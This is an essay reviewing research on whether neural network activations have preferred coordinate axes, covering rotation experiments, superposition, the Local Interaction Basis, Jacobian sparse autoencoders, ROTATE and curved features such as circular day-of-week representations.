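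*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2024) tests whether Adam benefits from the standard axes by rotating the coordinates in which Adam computes its steps, leaving the network itself unchanged. Random rotations of the whole parameter space slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter language model by 16% and of an image transformer by 96%, but barely affected ResNet-50, an older type of image network. Rotations among the weights leading into a single neuron did no harm. Rotations taken from the singular value decomposition of the gradients, updated every 250 steps, made the language model train faster than it did on the standard axes.

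The training method can affect which function a network learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started with transformers that were identical except for a rotation inside each attention head that cancels out. The copies stayed equivalent under ordinary gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine the heads' attention differed by 56%. This supports Wentworth's suggestion that training is one source of preferred coordinates, though coordinates that arise from Adam need not be the most interpretable.

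In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the original axes with rotated ones in the residual streams of 12 language models. For each unit of a second model, they picked the best-matching axis of the first on some sentences and measured the correlation on others. The correlation averaged 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in every comparison. The original axes also matched brain scans and linguistic features such as grammaticality better, on average, than randomly rotated axes did. But for every model and every target, a rotation learned for the purpose did better still, usually by a wide margin. One shared rotation worked about as well for all 16 feature tasks as separate rotations did.

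This is encouraging for Baker's general idea, because a single rotation can expose a lot that the original axes hide. It's weaker support for his method, since de Varda and colleagues found their rotations by aiming at known targets rather than at zeros. The original axes may already be good when the activations come straight out of a nonlinear function, as Baker's did. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits built from neurons just after the nonlinear function were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates one matrix multiplication later.

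In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) come closest to answering the question about coordinate freedom. They searched for coordinates that separate two tasks, then deleted one group of coordinates at a time to see whether one task failed while the other still worked. In a network with smooth nonlinear functions, the separation score was 0.00 using single neurons, 0.37 after a learned rotation and 0.47 after a more general linear map.

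Further tests showed that the search's freedom to choose coordinates was not enough to create the separation. In ten networks that judged either motion or colour, the learned maps scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps learned from shuffled answers. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, even the best general linear map never scored above 0.052.

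Baker could easily have run a similar control by rotating the inputs of the middle layer at random, then searching again for the output rotation that gives the sparsest Jacobian. The random rotation keeps the singular values but scrambles any sparse pattern that depended on the original inputs. If the second search produced about as many near-zero entries as the first, the sparsity in Baker's picture would be a result of the search.

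## More features than neurons, and the methods that followed

Even a rotation that passed all these tests would give a layer of 100 neurons only 100 directions to measure along. The longest exchange under Baker's post was about whether that is enough. A commenter raised the possibility of superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons. In that case, no rotation could give every feature its own direction.

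### Why a network might share its neurons

The commenter imagined two independent features, each present in 5% of inputs. Both are present in 0.0025 of inputs, or 0.25%. (The comment mistakenly gives 0.00025.) Exactly one is present in 9.5%. A single neuron that served both features and failed only when they occurred together would therefore be right on 99.75% of all inputs, and on about 97% of those containing either feature. A second neuron would add little, and the network could use it for something else.

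Suppose a and b are the nonnegative strengths of the two features, and a single activation holds z = a − b. The next layer can recover a by replacing negative values of z with zero, and b by doing the same to −z. This works unless both features are present. If both have strength 1, then z = 0 and the next layer recovers 0 for each. A single activation has only one axis, so no rotation can separate a from b.

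With two activations, a network can hold three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2).

The next layer measures the activations along each direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the measurements are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both present at that strength, the results are ½, ½ and 0, so both still register, but at half strength. Rotation keeps the axes at right angles to each other, and these directions are not at right angles, so at most one of the three features can lie along an axis.

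Baker's picture of one data point can't rule out superposition, because a search at a single point can find a sparse Jacobian even when there are more features than neurons. When only the first feature is present, the next layer's Jacobian has one non-zero row, and an axis along the first feature's direction leaves that row with a single non-zero entry. An input with only the second feature gives an equally sparse Jacobian, but with different axes.

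The commenters had only indirect evidence about real networks. One pointed to language models that Anthropic had trained with SoLU, an activation function that discourages superposition. Performance fell, then recovered when Anthropic added a normalisation step that makes superposition possible again. The commenter took this as some evidence that the original models relied on superposition, but acknowledged that something else could explain the recovery.

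### The replies

One commenter replied that such a network still has its own basis, which doesn't match human concepts. If dog heads and car fronts never appear together in the training images, the network might use one feature for both, and to the network they would be "the same thing". The objector answered that a later layer can still tell them apart, as with z = a − b. The commenter then withdrew the "same thing" claim and proposed instead that the network has a concept with no short description in human terms.

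That position is coherent for someone who wants to find the network's own units, which was this commenter's stated goal, but it doesn't help Baker's method much. If the next layer uses a and b separately, a description with a single coordinate z leaves out a distinction in the network's own computation.

The same commenter also expected superposition to matter less in more general systems. A person can plan to drive a car on the moon, which requires a concept of a car that isn't mixed up with the concept of a road. A system that must handle such unfamiliar combinations would need features that combine freely. The objector replied that some features exclude each other in any setting. For instance, an image has room for only so many objects, and a word is a noun, a verb or something else. Sharing directions among features like these does little harm, however general the system becomes. I expect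 both pressures to exist, so we can't tell from this argument how much superposition a given network has.

In a further reply, a commenter predicted that networks with zero training error would mostly avoid superposition. The commenter conceded the point after the objector explained the 5% example, but still thought networks could be made sparser.

The objector agreed with that last part. The original comment was a warning about looking for a basis among the activations, not about sparse descriptions in general. One could instead build an "expanded" view of the network with one neuron per feature, but the objector doubted this was practical, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

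Researchers have since tried both approaches. None of the papers on the three methods below cites Baker's post, so the methods have a similar aim but don't build on it.

### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, starts from two possible reasons why single neurons are hard to interpret. The network may have more features than dimensions. Or it may have no more features than dimensions, but with directions that don't line up with the neurons. The researchers chose to test the second possibility because it is simpler. Their procedure has three steps:

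1. Rotate each layer's activations onto their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most over the dataset. Drop the directions with almost no variation and rescale the others to vary equally.
2. Working backwards from the output, compute the Jacobian J from each layer to the next at every data point. Add up the tables JᵀJ and rotate onto the directions that this total only stretches, which are the singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall table.
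3. Drop the directions that don't affect the next layer, and scale each remaining direction by the size of its effect.

This procedure gives the sparsest possible interactions for a single data point. For a whole dataset it is a guess, and the researchers say they have not proved it is the best choice. In the example with three features in two dimensions, if the features are equally common, the total of JᵀJ is the same in every direction, so the second step gives no basis for choosing one set of axes over another.

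The researchers compared their basis with the principal components alone. They ranked the connections between layers by strength and deleted as many of the weakest as they could while the model still performed well.

They first trained five small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count wraps round to 0 after 112. In the new basis, keeping 99.9% accuracy took fewer connections across the attention layer in all five models, but across the layer of ordinary neurons it took fewer in only three. The new directions were no easier to interpret overall. Ideally, each would follow a single frequency, but clearly more of them did so than principal components in only one model.

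The results were better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The five networks each had two hidden layers of 60 neurons, much like Baker's digit network. In every network, the new basis needed fewer connections between each pair of layers. The two hidden layers had some 3,600 connections between them, but about 25 per pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. One direction in each layer separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the full network, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set that direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

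This is better support for Baker's idea than his own pictures, because one basis served the whole dataset and the network still worked after the deletions. But these networks classified fewer than half the photographs correctly, and the comparison was only with principal components.

The method largely failed on language models. In GPT2-small (85 million parameters), the researchers could delete 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis if they accepted a fairly large rise in the model's error. The new basis was slightly sparser in some layers, but its directions were no more interpretable. The first four mostly tracked a word's position in the text, and a random selection of the others had no clear meaning. The researchers suspected that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to the method's assumption. That seems plausible, though their guess about which axes to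 use could also have caused the failure.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder drops the limit of n directions. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a longer list s, with most entries zero, and then tries to rebuild x from s:

s = TopK(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d s + b_d.

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_d is a direction, and there can be many more directions than neurons, so three features in two dimensions could each have their own entry in s. Unlike a rotation, this method loses information, because x̂ only approximates x.

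Ordinary sparse autoencoders make the activations sparse but not the computation between them. An output feature might still depend on every active input feature. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this by training two autoencoders together, one on the input x of a block of neurons in a language model and one on its output y. The training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

(with the first two terms averaged), where J is the Jacobian from the input features to the output features. The last term rewards a sparse Jacobian, as Baker's search did, but measures sparsity by the sum of absolute values. λ sets the weight of this term relative to accurate reconstruction.

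With 32,000 features on each side, J would have about a billion entries for every token. But TopK leaves only k features active on each side. The researchers used k = 32, so at most 1,024 entries can be non-zero. Using a formula for only those entries, they could train a pair of autoencoders in about twice the time one ordinary autoencoder takes.

They tested the method on three Pythia language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The Jacobians had far fewer large entries than with ordinary autoencoders, and reconstruction was only slightly worse at a well-chosen λ. Automated interpretability scores were about the same. In one strongly connected pair of features, both were active just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "couldn't".

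The researchers also checked whether the Jacobian predicts the effect of large changes, since it measures only the effect of tiny ones. They lowered an input feature with a median value of 2.5 by 1, and the output changed by almost exactly the predicted amount in 97.7% of cases. So in these models a near-zero entry usually means a weak connection. The same check would be useful for any method that relies on Jacobians, including Baker's.

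### The rescaling objection

As a control, the researchers repeated the training on language models whose weights they had randomized. The trained models gave much sparser Jacobians, which suggests that the sparsity depends partly on what the model has learned and not only on the autoencoders.

A reader of the researchers' LessWrong post about the method pointed out a flaw in the comparison, which counted entries above fixed thresholds such as 0.01. Suppose all 1,024 entries are 0.02 in the random model, and training only divides the block's output by three. The entries shrink to about 0.007, and the share above the threshold falls from 100% to zero, although each output depends on the inputs in the same proportions as before. Baker's measure has a similar weakness.

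The reader suggested measures that ignore overall scale, such as kurtosis, but noted that even these would change if someone stretched the activations along one direction. One of the researchers agreed with much of this. This researcher had considered dividing by the root of the sum of squares, but thought it depended too much on the many small entries. It seemed more promising to them to divide by the largest entry, or by a measure that gives large entries more weight. They didn't regard the comparison with random models as a central claim, and said a revision might include more statistics on it.

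The paper does answer the objection for a different comparison, between Jacobian and ordinary autoencoders on the same trained model. If the Jacobian had only shrunk, its largest entries would have shrunk along with the rest. Instead, measures dominated by the largest entries stayed roughly the same while the sum of absolute values fell, so the new training term does produce real sparsity. The abstract of *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* in the 2025 conference proceedings still presents sparsity as something language models learn through training, but threshold counts alone can't establish that.

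### Rotating one neuron at a time

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, returned to rotations with a method called ROTATE. It works on the weights of one neuron in a language model. These weights form a vector w, which a fixed table U converts into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. ROTATE looks for a rotated vector v = Rw whose scores z = vU have high kurtosis, so that a few tokens stand out from the rest. It minimises

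−λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v),

where the cosine term keeps v close to the original weights. The method then masks the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis and searches again. After 50 rounds, a neuron has up to 50 directions, which the researchers call vocabulary channels. (Strictly, each R is a reflection, but it preserves lengths and angles just as a rotation does.)

Baker used one rotation to redescribe a whole layer. ROTATE uses many, each applied to a single vector, so the resulting directions needn't be perpendicular and can outnumber the dimensions. It doesn't examine connections between layers, so it can't show whether they are sparse. It starts from tokens, which already have meanings, much as Baker started from pixels. The rescaling objection doesn't apply to ROTATE, because kurtosis doesn't change when all the scores shrink together.

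Some independent evidence supports using kurtosis as a guide. In Llama-2-7B, the typical neuron that earlier work had linked to a single concept had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. In another model, kurtosis rose sharply early in training.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel in words and then wrote texts that matched the description. These texts activated the neuron more strongly than unrelated texts for 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer. The range was 33% to 49% for features from existing sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Removing a channel from the weights that a neuron uses to write its output cut that channel's tokens by 87% to 90% in text the model generated from those weights. Removing a different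 channel increased those tokens slightly.

These results suggest that a rotation can separate several functions of one neuron. They don't show that ROTATE is better than sparse autoencoders in general, because the researchers took autoencoders trained on the model's residual stream and adapted them to single neurons. The main tests also used layers that align closely with the vocabulary, so a feature with no clear link to particular tokens would be harder to find.

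### Features that are not straight directions

All three methods look for features along straight lines, whether n lines or many more, but some features have a different shape. For example, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and use the circle to work out which day falls a given number of days later.

A circle needs two coordinates, and rotating the axes only turns it. If a layer adds three days by turning the circle through three sevenths of a full turn, both outputs depend on both inputs. Rotating the output axes can undo that turn and make the Jacobian sparse. But adding two days needs a different turn, so no single rotation makes the Jacobian sparse for both additions. This layer would count as tangled under Baker's score, even though its rule is simple.

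*The Local Interaction Basis* contains a similar case from GPT2-small, where two of the four position directions rise and fall like waves along the text and together trace part of a helix. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for position in a document can validly be described both as a family of separate features and as points along a single curve. A large set of directions can therefore capture a curved feature in pieces, but this may hide that the pieces belong together.

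A rotation could still be useful here if the aim were to find groups of axes instead of single ones. A circle, for example, would fit in a group of two. Avrahamy and colleagues cite a method of this kind by Huang and Hahn (2026), which learns a rotation of the activations without labels and divides the new axes into groups.
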